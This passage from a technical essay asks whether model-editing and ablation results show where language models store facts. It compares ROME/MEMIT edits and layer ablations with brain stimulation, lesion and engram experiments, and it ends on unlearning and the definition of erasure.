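A simpler test adds the word "not". In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used nine editing methods descended from ROME to make 2,000 edits per dataset, in batches of 100. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They asked the edited model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also did the reverse, editing with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" and testing without the "not".

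The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer ("English" in the example) after edits with MEMIT.

| Dataset | Edited with "is", asked "is" | Edited with "is", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| ZSRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |
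| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |

Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they write that all the methods collapse on all the datasets. On Wiki-CounterFact, the edited model seldom gave the new answer after "is not", although edits there were also less successful to begin with. On the other three datasets, models edited with any of the nine methods clearly tended to give the new answer even after "is not".

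In the last column, the edited-in sentence, "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is not English", was already true, so the model had no reason to change its answer. The edit still made the model say "English" in most cases. The method chooses the new value only to make "English" more probable after the prompt, and a vector that does this has much the same effect whether or not the prompt contains "not". An edit can therefore meet its target without giving the model the fact in the sentence.

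Liu and colleagues compare this to adversarial attacks, such as a tiny change to a picture that makes a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. They argue that editing also searches for the smallest change that produces the desired output, so it tends to find shortcuts that bypass meaning. The comparison is plausible and fits the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues found, but Liu and colleagues infer the shortcuts from the model's answers without examining its activations.

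Part of the failure would occur even if the model did store the fact at the subject's name. An MLP layer adds the same vector at "Darrieux" whether "is" or "is not" follows. Only later layers can account for the "not", and they would have to do so for learned facts too. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the unedited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If it does so about as often as the edited model gives the edited answer, the edited fact behaves like a learned one. If it rarely does, the edit must be overriding a step that normally handles negation. Without this baseline, the negation test exposes a weakness in editing benchmarks but doesn't show whether edits reach the model's own store.

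In their other test, the edited model judges whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" are true or false. On Multi-CounterFact, the nine methods made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct give the new answer in 65.0% to 93.5% of cases, but it judged the corresponding statement true in only 27.0% to 37.3%. For Llama-3, the ranges were 95.6% to 98.4% and 46.1% to 76.5%.

This test comes closer to having a baseline, because Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model had judged true both before and after the edit. The model had called most of the remaining statements false, which suggests that it could use the old fact in this format, though a model that simply tends to answer "false" would do the same. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva found that learned facts don't always carry over between formats either. The gap is evidence that edits and learned facts differ, but we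 would need the same measurement on newly learned facts to know how strong that evidence is.

Broader studies have similar findings. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) reports that editing methods often score well by imitating the target output without changing the model's internal beliefs. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) finds that editing bare answers into a model often updates its medical knowledge only superficially, and that editing in explanations the model wrote itself generalises better. The quality of an edit thus depends on what one writes into the weights as well as where.

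### Does the old fact survive the edit?

After ROME edits to GPT-J, He and colleagues found the original answer among the model's ten most probable next tokens in 46% of cases. They suggest that an edit leaves the old fact in place and adds a stronger signal that competes with it. The new signal can also be too strong when a question combines two facts. After an edit to the first fact at layer 5, the intermediate answer ("Eiffel Tower") displaced a correct final answer ("France") in 29.8% of the cases that the model would otherwise have got right, compared with 3.2% in the unedited model. With copies of the edit in six layers, the figure was 55.8%.

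The 46% needs a comparison, because "France" may be among the ten most probable answers to any question about a landmark's country. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) gives stronger evidence of suppression. It reports that a single trained mask, which selects a subset of the weights changed by ROME and MEMIT, reversed 80% of the edits used to train it and over 70% of other edits. Applying the mask during editing cut the success rate from 98% to 38%. The mask worked by removing excessive attention in later layers, so edits to many different facts seem to depend on a common mechanism there.

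The old fact survived the edit, but the mask cannot show whether it was stored in the edited layer or elsewhere. A rank-one update adds a term to $W$ and leaves the original matrix in the sum. If the tower's "Paris" pair had been in $W$, the added term would cancel its effect without erasing it, and disabling that term would bring "Paris" back. The old answer would also return if it had come from other layers and the edit had merely outweighed it.

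## What brain stimulation and lesion studies show about the same inference

For more than a century, neuroscientists have used two kinds of intervention to locate brain functions. They stimulate a region and see what behaviour appears, or they damage or silence it and see what behaviour is lost. A weight edit resembles stimulation because it produces an answer the model did not give before. Ablation, which switches off or replaces a component, resembles a lesion. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also compares ablation to a lesion, and counts the noise in causal tracing as a form of ablation. On that view, a causal trace lesions the subject's name and then repairs one hidden state.

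| Method | In a brain | In a language model | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Recording from neurons | Probing activations | The information is present there |
| Producing | Stimulating a region | Steering or editing a layer | Changing this place is sufficient for the behaviour, given the rest of the system |
| Abolishing | Lesioning or silencing a region | Ablating a layer | The behaviour needed this place under the conditions of the test |

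None of these results shows by itself that a region normally produces the behaviour. Stimulation may cause the behaviour by a route that the brain doesn't otherwise take, and a lesion may disrupt the behaviour by disturbing other regions that produce it. The most convincing experiments combine methods, so that what researchers observe in a region predicts what happens when they intervene there.

### Stimulation that matched the recordings

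Salzman, Britten and Newsome published an experiment of this kind in 1990. They studied area MT, a part of a monkey's visual cortex where each neuron fires more for one direction of motion and less for the opposite one. Nearby neurons tend to prefer the same direction. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation in the visual cortex, describes the design. Rhesus monkeys watched a patch of moving dots and reported its overall direction by looking at one of two targets, with a drink as the reward for a correct answer. The researchers recorded from a cluster of neurons to find its preferred direction, then stimulated the cluster electrically while the monkey watched the dots. The monkeys' judgements shifted towards the cluster's preferred direction.

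A later study, *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, used the same kind of task while stimulating 102 sites in three monkeys (38, 36 and 28). Some of the dots moved together, in the preferred or the opposite direction, while the rest jumped to random positions. Changing the share that moved together made the judgement easier or harder and let the researchers measure how far the current biased it.

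The match between recording and stimulation is better evidence than a successful edit because the two could easily have disagreed. If the current had only disturbed the area, regardless of the neurons' preferences, it should have pushed judgements towards the preferred direction at about half the sites. The chance of ten sites in a row all shifting that way would then be about one in a thousand. All the sites test the same hypothesis, that judgements of motion draw on signals in MT, so their evidence adds up, unlike evidence from edits to different facts. Hase and colleagues looked for the corresponding match in language models, fact by fact, and found almost none.

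In brains too, the sites where stimulation changes behaviour may not match the sites that represent the relevant information. *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons* reports a study of how monkeys judge whether a surface is glossy. The sites where the researchers found gloss-selective neurons did not correspond precisely to the sites where stimulation changed the monkeys' judgements, a mismatch that stimulation alone would not have revealed. One explanation they consider is that the monkeys relied on brightness or contrast instead of gloss.

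Location is also hard to infer from electrical stimulation. The current excites passing fibres as well as the cell bodies near the electrode, as *Spatio-temporal activation patterns of neuronal population evoked by optostimulation* notes, so it can activate cells whose bodies lie elsewhere. Histed and colleagues reported in 2009 that stimulation activated scattered cells, some of them far from the electrode, but other researchers found activation confined to very few cells. *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* suggests that the recording tools could explain the disagreement. The spread looks small if a device misses many cells and large if it needs strong currents to detect a response. If the spread is wide, a behaviour produced by stimulating one site may depend on cells somewhere else.

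### Cells that learning had already marked

Optogenetics gives researchers more control over which cells they stimulate. They make chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then activate those neurons with light. In memory research, they can target the neurons that are active while the animal learns. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* explains the procedure. Active neurons switch on a gene called c-fos, which in specially bred mice leads to production of the light-sensitive protein. The drug doxycycline blocks this production. Researchers withdraw the drug only while the mouse is learning, so only the cells active at that time produce the protein.

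*Neurophotonics Approaches for the Study of Pattern Separation* describes two experiments with tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Liu and colleagues tagged cells that were active while mice learned to fear a place, and reactivating these cells with light brought back the fear response. Ramirez and colleagues (2013) then created a false memory. They tagged the cells that were active in a harmless place, A, and reactivated them with light while shocking the mouse in a different place, B. The mouse came to associate A with the shock, although it had never been shocked there. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) presents this as the last of three steps, after isolating the cells of one memory and showing that reactivating them is sufficient for recall.

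A later study, *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, used the same procedure with a longer gap. Researchers tagged the cells that were active when 17-day-old mice explored a place, A, then reactivated those cells at 63 days while shocking the mice in a new place, C. When the mice returned to A, they froze more than before, and a control group tested in another place did not freeze. The return to A involved no artificial stimulation. The place itself reactivated the tagged cells, which links them to the cells the brain uses in normal recall.

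In the mouse experiments, the researchers chose cells that had been active during learning, before they knew what stimulating them would do. An edit built from scratch lacks this link to learning. The light can make tagged cells fire, but its pulses contain no description of place A, so the content of the memory has to come from connections that the brain already had. In ROME, the content comes from the search for a new vector, and the layer may never have produced a similar one before the edit.

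Tagging also allows a proper control, because researchers can stimulate cells tagged on a different occasion. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity* (Jou, Hurtado and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained mice for four days to avoid a shock zone in a circular arena. The mice also spent time in a similar, neutral arena where they never received a shock and showed no avoidance. The researchers then tagged cells in three groups:

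- seven mice that received the tag around a session in the shock arena
- six mice that received the tag around a session in the neutral arena
- four mice that received a tag without the light-sensitive protein in the shock arena

Two weeks later, they put each mouse in the neutral arena and shone light into its hippocampus. The first group avoided the area that corresponded to the shock zone, and the other two groups did not. Each mouse in the first group also tended to stay in the part of the arena it had preferred in its last training session. The groups are small, but the controls show how often the light produces avoidance when the cells are not part of the memory. Researchers who edit language models need to know how often edits at the wrong layers succeed, and that rate turned out to be high.

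Activation patching is the closest counterpart of such an experiment in a language model, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to the false-memory experiment. The comparison is good because in both cases the researcher replays a state that the system itself produced. But the paper overstates the evidence when it concludes such brain studies establish that specific groups of neurons implement particular functions.

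Jou and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus of mice while using light to stimulate tagged cells. As the mice ran round a track for food, 22% of tagged cells fired more under the light, and so did 19% of untagged cells. Under anaesthesia, 45% of the recorded cells took on the rhythm of the light, though only 15% were tagged. During stimulation, cells that fire at particular places kept doing so, and pairs of cells that had tended to fire together still did. Jou and colleagues conclude that the light prompted the hippocampal network to produce one of its existing patterns rather than imposing a pattern of its own, and they advise caution about treating such experiments as evidence of direct causation.

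Reactivating the tagged cells may therefore trigger the memory even if those cells don't store all of it. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* reports that one fear memory involved cells in many brain regions, and the researchers tested candidate regions by tagging cells there and reactivating them. Successful reactivation in several regions is better evidence of distributed storage than successful edits at several places in a language model would be, because the tagged cells in each region were selected by their activity during learning.

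### Lesions, recovery and spare capacity

Brain scans show which regions are active during a task, and *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) argues that lesions show which ones the task needs. Stimulation can't show this. The paper reports that the location of stroke damage alone predicts over 60% of the variation in the severity of chronic aphasia, a loss of language ability. It recommends lesion data as an outside standard for language model interpretability, which otherwise has trouble telling essential computations from dispensable ones.

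A region can be necessary for a memory without storing it. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes the patient H.M., who lost most of his hippocampus in an operation and afterwards could barely form new memories. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus plays a crucial part in acquiring memories, which is different from storing them. It is also hard to infer the location of damage from a symptom. After Broca linked damage in one area to difficulty in producing speech, some researchers assumed that patients with this difficulty must have damage in that area. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* points out that when a function depends on several regions, the symptom shows only that some part of the system is damaged.

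When two regions can do the same job, a lesion to only one may have no visible effect. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus both connect to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes, and electrically stimulating either one triggers a rapid eye movement. *Methods matter*, a primer on these techniques, reports that permanently destroying one region causes only a passing deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one. The six layers that share a fact in the toy model behave the same way.

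Brain regions can also restore each other's activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues on a motor area of the mouse brain that maintains a planned movement during a delay. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, the pattern did not recover before the delay ended. Either hemisphere could therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other. The researchers could detect this only by comparing the effects of silencing one hemisphere and silencing both, since silencing or stimulating one side alone would not have revealed it.

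How long a region stays silent matters too. Otchy and colleagues (2015) studied the learned song of zebra finches. Temporarily silencing a brain region disrupted the song at once, while permanently destroying the same region caused a deficit from which the birds recovered. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* explains that the sudden loss of input disturbed a second region downstream, and the song returned once that region had adjusted its activity. The temporary experiment alone would have suggested that the silenced region was essential for singing. The permanent lesion is also ambiguous, because an animal may recover either if the region was never needed or if another region took over its function.

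The brain may compensate for silenced cells while an experiment is still under way. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes how Trouche and colleagues tagged the 6% of cells in one part of the hippocampus that had been active when mice were in a place associated with cocaine. When the researchers silenced these cells with light, other cells that had been quiet immediately became active. The researchers used this new pattern to give the place a neutral meaning, and the mice stopped preferring it. Hu and colleagues compare such effects with self-repair in language models, where later components partly compensate for attention heads that a researcher has removed. The amount of compensation varies between inputs.

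Activity that tracks a behaviour may not be necessary for it. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of a monkey's brain fire persistently while the animal plans an eye movement, and many researchers thought they help form the decision. Katz and colleagues reported in 2016 that inactivating LIP did not impair judgements about moving dots. In the storage debate, LIP would be a place that carries the information but that the system doesn't need.

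*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* notes that other researchers found a bias in monkeys' choices after inactivating LIP on one side. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* tested two monkeys on moving dots and two on which of two flashed targets had appeared first. It found deficits that faded as the animals compensated. A null result can therefore mean either that LIP does nothing for the decision or that the rest of the brain compensates before the experimenter can measure the effect.

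### A radio and a microprocessor

In an interview for Web of Stories, the psychologist Richard Gregory used a radio to explain the problem with inferring what a part does from what happens when it is removed. A radio may start to howl when you take out a part, but that part was not a howl suppressor. Removing it has produced a different machine, in which every remaining part works under new conditions. Gregory still accepted that broad functions such as vision have locations in the brain. The same problem arises when something is added, because a model with an edited layer is also a different machine.

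Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the inference on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles, accurately enough for its 3,510 transistors to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. They indicate that they tested every transistor, which would leave 385 whose removal stopped only one or two games.

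These 385 transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and some games happen to use an operation that others do not. Jonas and Kording therefore call it grossly misleading to label one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because Donkey Kong fails without it and the other games still run. The intervention was perfectly precise and its effect was real and selective, yet the conclusion that the transistor's function is specific to Donkey Kong would be wrong. Step 3 of the argument for the storage claim also relies on selectivity as evidence.

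The result for the 1,560 transistors is just as relevant to ablation. Like layer 3 of the toy model, a transistor that every game needs cannot hold the content of any one game. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The corresponding test for facts is whether an intervention affects only one fact or everything the model can say about the subject. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives related advice, which is to work out what a behaviour involves before looking for the circuits behind it.

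### Four criteria for tying a memory to a change

Memory researchers have had to decide what evidence would show that a particular physical change stores a memory. *Synaptic plasticity and memory* (Martin, Grimwood and Morris, 2000) states the hypothesis that changes in the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, are both necessary and sufficient for storing information, and proposes criteria for judging it. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* summarises these criteria as four tests, which the table applies to the claim that layer L stores a fact.

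| Criterion | For a memory in an animal | For a fact at layer L | What a ROME edit provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Learning changes synapses in a detectable way | Learning the fact changes L's weights in a detectable way | Nothing |
| Mimicry | Making the same changes in an animal that never learned creates the same memory | Making the same changes in a model that never learned the fact gives it the fact | A different change, in a model that already has most of the ingredients |
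| Anterograde alteration | Preventing the changes prevents learning | Freezing L during training prevents the model from learning the fact | Nothing |
| Retrograde alteration | Interfering with the changes afterwards erases the memory | Undoing the changes at L erases the fact | Nothing |

A ROME edit comes closest to mimicry, since it changes connections and a new "memory" appears, but it meets the criterion only in part. Mimicry requires the changes that learning would have made, and ROME computes its change without any record of what training did to the layer. Mimicry also requires a subject that has not learned the fact. GPT-2 XL has not learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but it has already learned to recognise the tower, represent Rome and turn a representation of a city into an answer. Finally, the edit should produce the same memory that learning would, and edited models often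 fail on questions that use synonyms or require two steps, which a model that had learned the fact could answer.

Animal experiments rarely meet this criterion either. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* finds very little evidence that mimicry is possible, and says that most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from blocking synaptic change before learning. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes one of the nearest attempts, an artificial memory created without any experience. Researchers stimulated the entry points for smell signals in a chosen pattern while also stimulating inputs to a region that signals reward or aversion. The animals later behaved as if they had learned to associate a smell with something good or bad. This is the animal experiment most like an edit from scratch, but the researchers supplied only patterns of activity,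 and the brain's own learning rules determined which synapses changed. When Jou and colleagues call their result mimicry, they also mean that they reproduced a pattern of activity, not a set of synaptic changes.

Hase and colleagues used edits to erase facts as well as to install them, but the erasing edits don't supply retrograde evidence, because they add a vector that opposes the old answer and don't undo the changes by which training put the fact into the model. Ablation comes closer to meeting the criterion, but it also removes everything else the layer does.

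The anterograde test has a weakness in both fields. If a model learns the fact while layer L is frozen, then other layers can learn it, but L might still have learned it in ordinary training. Lee and colleagues taught models new facts through a random 10% of the MLP columns, so freezing one layer would probably just shift the learning elsewhere.

### Where the parallel fails

A language model is much easier to experiment on than a brain. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that manipulations of brains are usually less precise than those of artificial networks. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* explains that trying to silence a whole brain region risks silencing its neighbours and exaggerating the deficit, while any part left active may be enough to preserve the behaviour. In patients, damage from a stroke or tumour may cross several regions, and doctors often have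 no test results from before the damage, as *Structure–function relationships across scales* points out. A researcher can ablate layer 18 of a model without removing any other layer, compare the result with the intact model, and then restore the original weights.

The same access makes full mimicry possible in principle. A researcher can save a model's weights, train it on a new fact, subtract the old weights from the new ones and add only the difference at layer L to the saved model. Neuroscientists cannot do this synapse by synapse. If the saved model then had the fact, the changes that training made at L would be sufficient for it. That would be a much stronger result than a successful ROME edit, and because language model researchers can run this test, they have less reason than neuroscientists to settle for the weaker one.

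Ablation is also harder to interpret in models because a brain adapts after damage, while a model's weights stay the same between runs. The songbird experiment could be interpreted only because researchers could compare the first hours with the later recovery. Every ablation in a model is like the sudden silencing in the finches, because later layers receive input unlike any they received in training. Waiting will not separate the loss of a layer's contribution from the disturbance its removal causes. Self-repair during a single run is a fixed property of the network rather than a recovery.

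The most important difference between brain stimulation and weight edits is that the edits are optimised. An electrode delivers the same kind of current whatever behaviour the experimenter hopes to see, and light makes tagged cells fire regardless of what they represent. Because these tools are crude, they usually produce a specific behaviour only if the region itself contributes to it. ROME's vector is optimised to produce the target output, so it doesn't need a similar contribution from the layer.

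A tool that fails more often can therefore give better evidence. Suppose that crude stimulation produces a behaviour at 50% of the right sites and 5% of the wrong ones. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which would raise the probability that a site is the right one from 25% to 77%. For optimised edits, the rewrite scores in GPT-J suggested a ratio of about 1.03, which would barely change the same prior.

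## Testing whether removing the weights removes the fact

Removing weights adds no new answer, so it can't succeed the way an edit can, by outweighing what other layers contribute. In the toy model where layer 12 stores the fact, editing layer 18 changes the answer but deleting it does not. Removal should therefore often fail at the wrong layer, where an edit rarely does.

A removal test has four steps:

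1. Choose the weights on grounds other than the effect of removing them.
2. Ablate them. One can set their output to zero, replace it with its average over many texts (mean ablation), or replace it with their output on an unrelated text (resample ablation).
3. Ask for the fact in several wordings and indirectly, for example by asking which river flows past the Eiffel Tower. Also ask about the tower's height and about other landmarks.
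4. Ablate equal-sized sets of weights elsewhere, chosen at random as in the controls for edits, and compare.

### What blocking and zeroing show about recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known removal study of factual recall, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly.

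One experiment blocked attention to find out when information about the subject reaches the end of the prompt. It stopped the last token from reading the subject's tokens in a chosen band of layers and left everything else running. Blocking nine neighbouring layers in the middle-to-upper part of GPT-2 XL, or five in GPT-J, cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect came from earlier layers. The models therefore seem to read the relation first and the subject second.

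They then converted the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name into a ranking of the vocabulary and measured the share of the top 50 words that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share, the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the MLP outputs at that token to zero in ten consecutive early layers lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%. Zeroing attention outputs instead lowered it by less than 30%.

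Finally, they looked for the layer that picks out the attribute the prompt asks for. In 68.2% of prompts, the top word in some attention layer's output at the last token was the model's answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's stream just before attention extracted it, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked word. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked a token of the subject's name to the answer.

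In this account, early MLP layers add a lot of information about the Eiffel Tower to the residual stream at "Tower", and attention later selects "Paris", sometimes using an association stored in its own weights. No single layer stores the fact, so removing either enough of the early MLP layers or the right attention heads should stop the model from answering correctly.

But the experiment is weaker evidence about any particular fact. The attributes rate counts words related to the subject, so it could fall when a model loses "iron" and "Gustave" but retains the city. Zeroing ten layers also can't single out one of them, and it may prevent the model from assembling the name, as removing layer 3 does in the toy model. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that when they block attention, information may already have leaked to other tokens in earlier layers, which is partly why they blocked bands of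 layers.

### Attention and experts in newer models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) repeated these experiments on 17 models, with 100 CounterFact prompts per model. In most GPT and LLaMA models, early MLP layers mattered most at the subject's last token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also had large tracing effects.

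Two ways of removing a layer's contribution then disagreed. In the first, Choe and colleagues restored a clean state, as in causal tracing, but held one module at its corrupted output. They did this at the layers where each module's effect was most concentrated, and measured how much of the tracing effect disappeared:

| Model | MLP held corrupted | Attention held corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
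| LLaMA 3.2 (1B) | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen (1.5B) | 84% | 0% |

By this measure, attention hardly matters in the Qwen-based models. But when Choe and colleagues set attention outputs to zero in five consecutive early layers, these models produced far fewer words related to the subject. Choe and colleagues trust the second result, arguing that information can flow around a single blocked attention layer, and conclude that Qwen models store much of their factual knowledge in early attention.

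That conclusion goes too far, because early attention also brings "Eiffel" to the position of "Tower". Without early attention, the model may be unable to identify which tower the prompt is about, and every later lookup would fail. Choe and colleagues suggest differences in how models split names into tokens as a possible cause. The family pattern also has exceptions. LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention, and one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

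Another comparison suggests that MLP layers matter more than attention for factual words, though attention also matters. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) ablated a sliding window of layers and measured how much more this affected factual words than function words. The gap was 9.9 for MLP layers, 7.1 for attention and 9.8 for both together. If the two modules held separate parts of the facts, removing both should have had a larger effect than removing either alone.

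Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which allow a finer test. Each MLP layer consists of many small blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, studied GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have 128 experts in each such layer and use eight per token. They asked each obscure question in up to 42 languages. The models answered correctly in only some languages, so the researchers could identify the experts that the router used more when the answer was right. They discarded experts that the router used heavily for many questions and kept at most 25 per question.

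They then stopped the router from choosing these experts and asked again. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

| Experts deactivated | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those picked for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those picked for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

On average, the researchers removed about 20 of 5,760 experts in GLM and 17 of 6,144 in Qwen. This is the best evidence from removal studies that a small set of weights can matter much more for one fact than for others. The comparison somewhat favors this conclusion, though, because many experts picked at random or for another question would, like inactive neurons, have handled few of this question's tokens. The researchers also tested the picked experts on the same questions and languages they had used to pick them.

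The selected experts were spread across the layers, so the result doesn't support the idea that a fact is stored in a single layer. In GLM, deactivating them made the model fail in every language on only 69 of 381 questions. Deactivation also worked much less well on questions a model had answered correctly in over 80% of languages, perhaps because it knew those facts in more than one way. Bandarkar and colleagues say their method finds experts that matter for retrieval, and these experts may support some step of retrieval without storing the fact.

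A fairer control compares an expert with others that were active on the same prompt. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) does this by adding noise to the subject and then restoring the contributions of individual experts. In Qwen3, one expert repeatedly contributed to the recovery, whereas in Mixtral only the whole set of active experts stood out.

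*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) also found Mixtral robust to removal. Its score is 1 if the right answer always ranks first. Excluding the top ten experts for capital cities lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.93 in Mixtral, 1.0 to 0.76 in OLMoE and 0.71 to 0.40 in Qwen 1.5-MoE. How far removal can localise a fact therefore depends on the model.

### When the answer survives

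Layer L may have held the fact even if the model still answers "Paris" without L. Other components may have taken over, as other brain regions do after some lesions.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether later layers compensate when a layer is ablated, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top answer, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. Without compensation, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was smaller in most layers.

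After the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. For middle layers, these two compensating changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that contributed 2 points would seem to contribute only 0.6.

The answer can also survive a layer's removal because the layer's output never mattered. Suppose a layer adds 5 points to the score for Paris. If a later layer subtracts whatever the first one added, the two contribute a total of 0 with or without the first layer. If the later layer instead adds 5 points only when the first layer's are missing, the total is 5 either way. Removing the first layer doesn't change the total in either model, but that layer was the source of the answer only in the second.

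Some apparent compensation involves no backup at all. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a number $S$ proportional to its size. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, which magnifies everything that remains. For a component whose output goes straight to the final scores, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive

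$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

where $S'$ is the divisor after the ablation. Take an answer with a score of 10, to which the component contributed 0.5, and let $S/S'$ be 1.02. The change is $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so rescaling by 2% hides more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair in the attention heads they studied. The rest was noisy, and varied so much between tokens that an average says little about one prompt.

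The result also depends on the kind of ablation. For one attention head in a small model, the divisor shrank on 90.66% of the tokens examined after resample ablation, 98.75% after mean ablation and 100% after zeroing. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the right answer's score, even though that head had been supporting the right answer.

Layers also respond to each other in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, and reverses more when the previous layer adds more. Deleting a layer in such a model also reduces the next layer's correction, so the net loss is smaller than the deleted layer's output suggests. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so removal results from GPT-2 XL may not carry over to Llama or Gemma.

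To detect compensation, one can ablate layer L twice, once letting the outputs of later layers change and once holding them at their values from the intact run. If the answer weakens more when the outputs are held fixed, the later layers were compensating. For an MLP layer at "Tower", one would hold the later layers fixed only at that token, so that attention can still carry the altered stream to the end of the prompt. McGrath and colleagues measured effects at the last token, and their measure of direct effect is zero by definition for layers at earlier tokens. Another check is to remove the suspected backup together with L, which may be necessary in a mixture of experts. Bandarkar and colleagues found that deactivating experts corrected 3% to 4% of wrong answers, and took this as a sign that the model can reach answers by other routes.

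### When too much breaks

Conversely, a model can lose an answer when a layer is removed even if that layer didn't store the fact. The layer may only have prepared the subject's name for later layers or kept the residual stream within the range they can handle. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones, as expected if those layers do general work for the rest of the network.

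The remedy is to test what should survive if the storage claim is true. If the model can no longer give the tower's city but still gives its height and the Louvre's city, general damage is an unlikely explanation. If it loses every fact about the tower but none about the Louvre, the layer may hold a record of the tower, or it may only detect the name. If its predictions on ordinary text also get worse, the ablation was too crude to be informative. The swapped experts in the mixture-of-experts study served the same purpose.

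Ablating equal-sized sets of weights elsewhere is not a sufficient control, because the model's general performance depends more on some layers than others. Removing a random middle layer may be harmless while removing layer 0 breaks the model, even if layer 0 holds no more facts. Using several kinds of ablation also helps, because zeroing weights gives later layers unfamiliar inputs.

### Relearning the removed facts

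A model can also fail to give an answer that its weights still contain. Researchers who study unlearning ran into this problem because their methods often hide facts without erasing them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of erasure. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Erasure is complete if

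$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Someone who inspected the weights could then do no better than guess.

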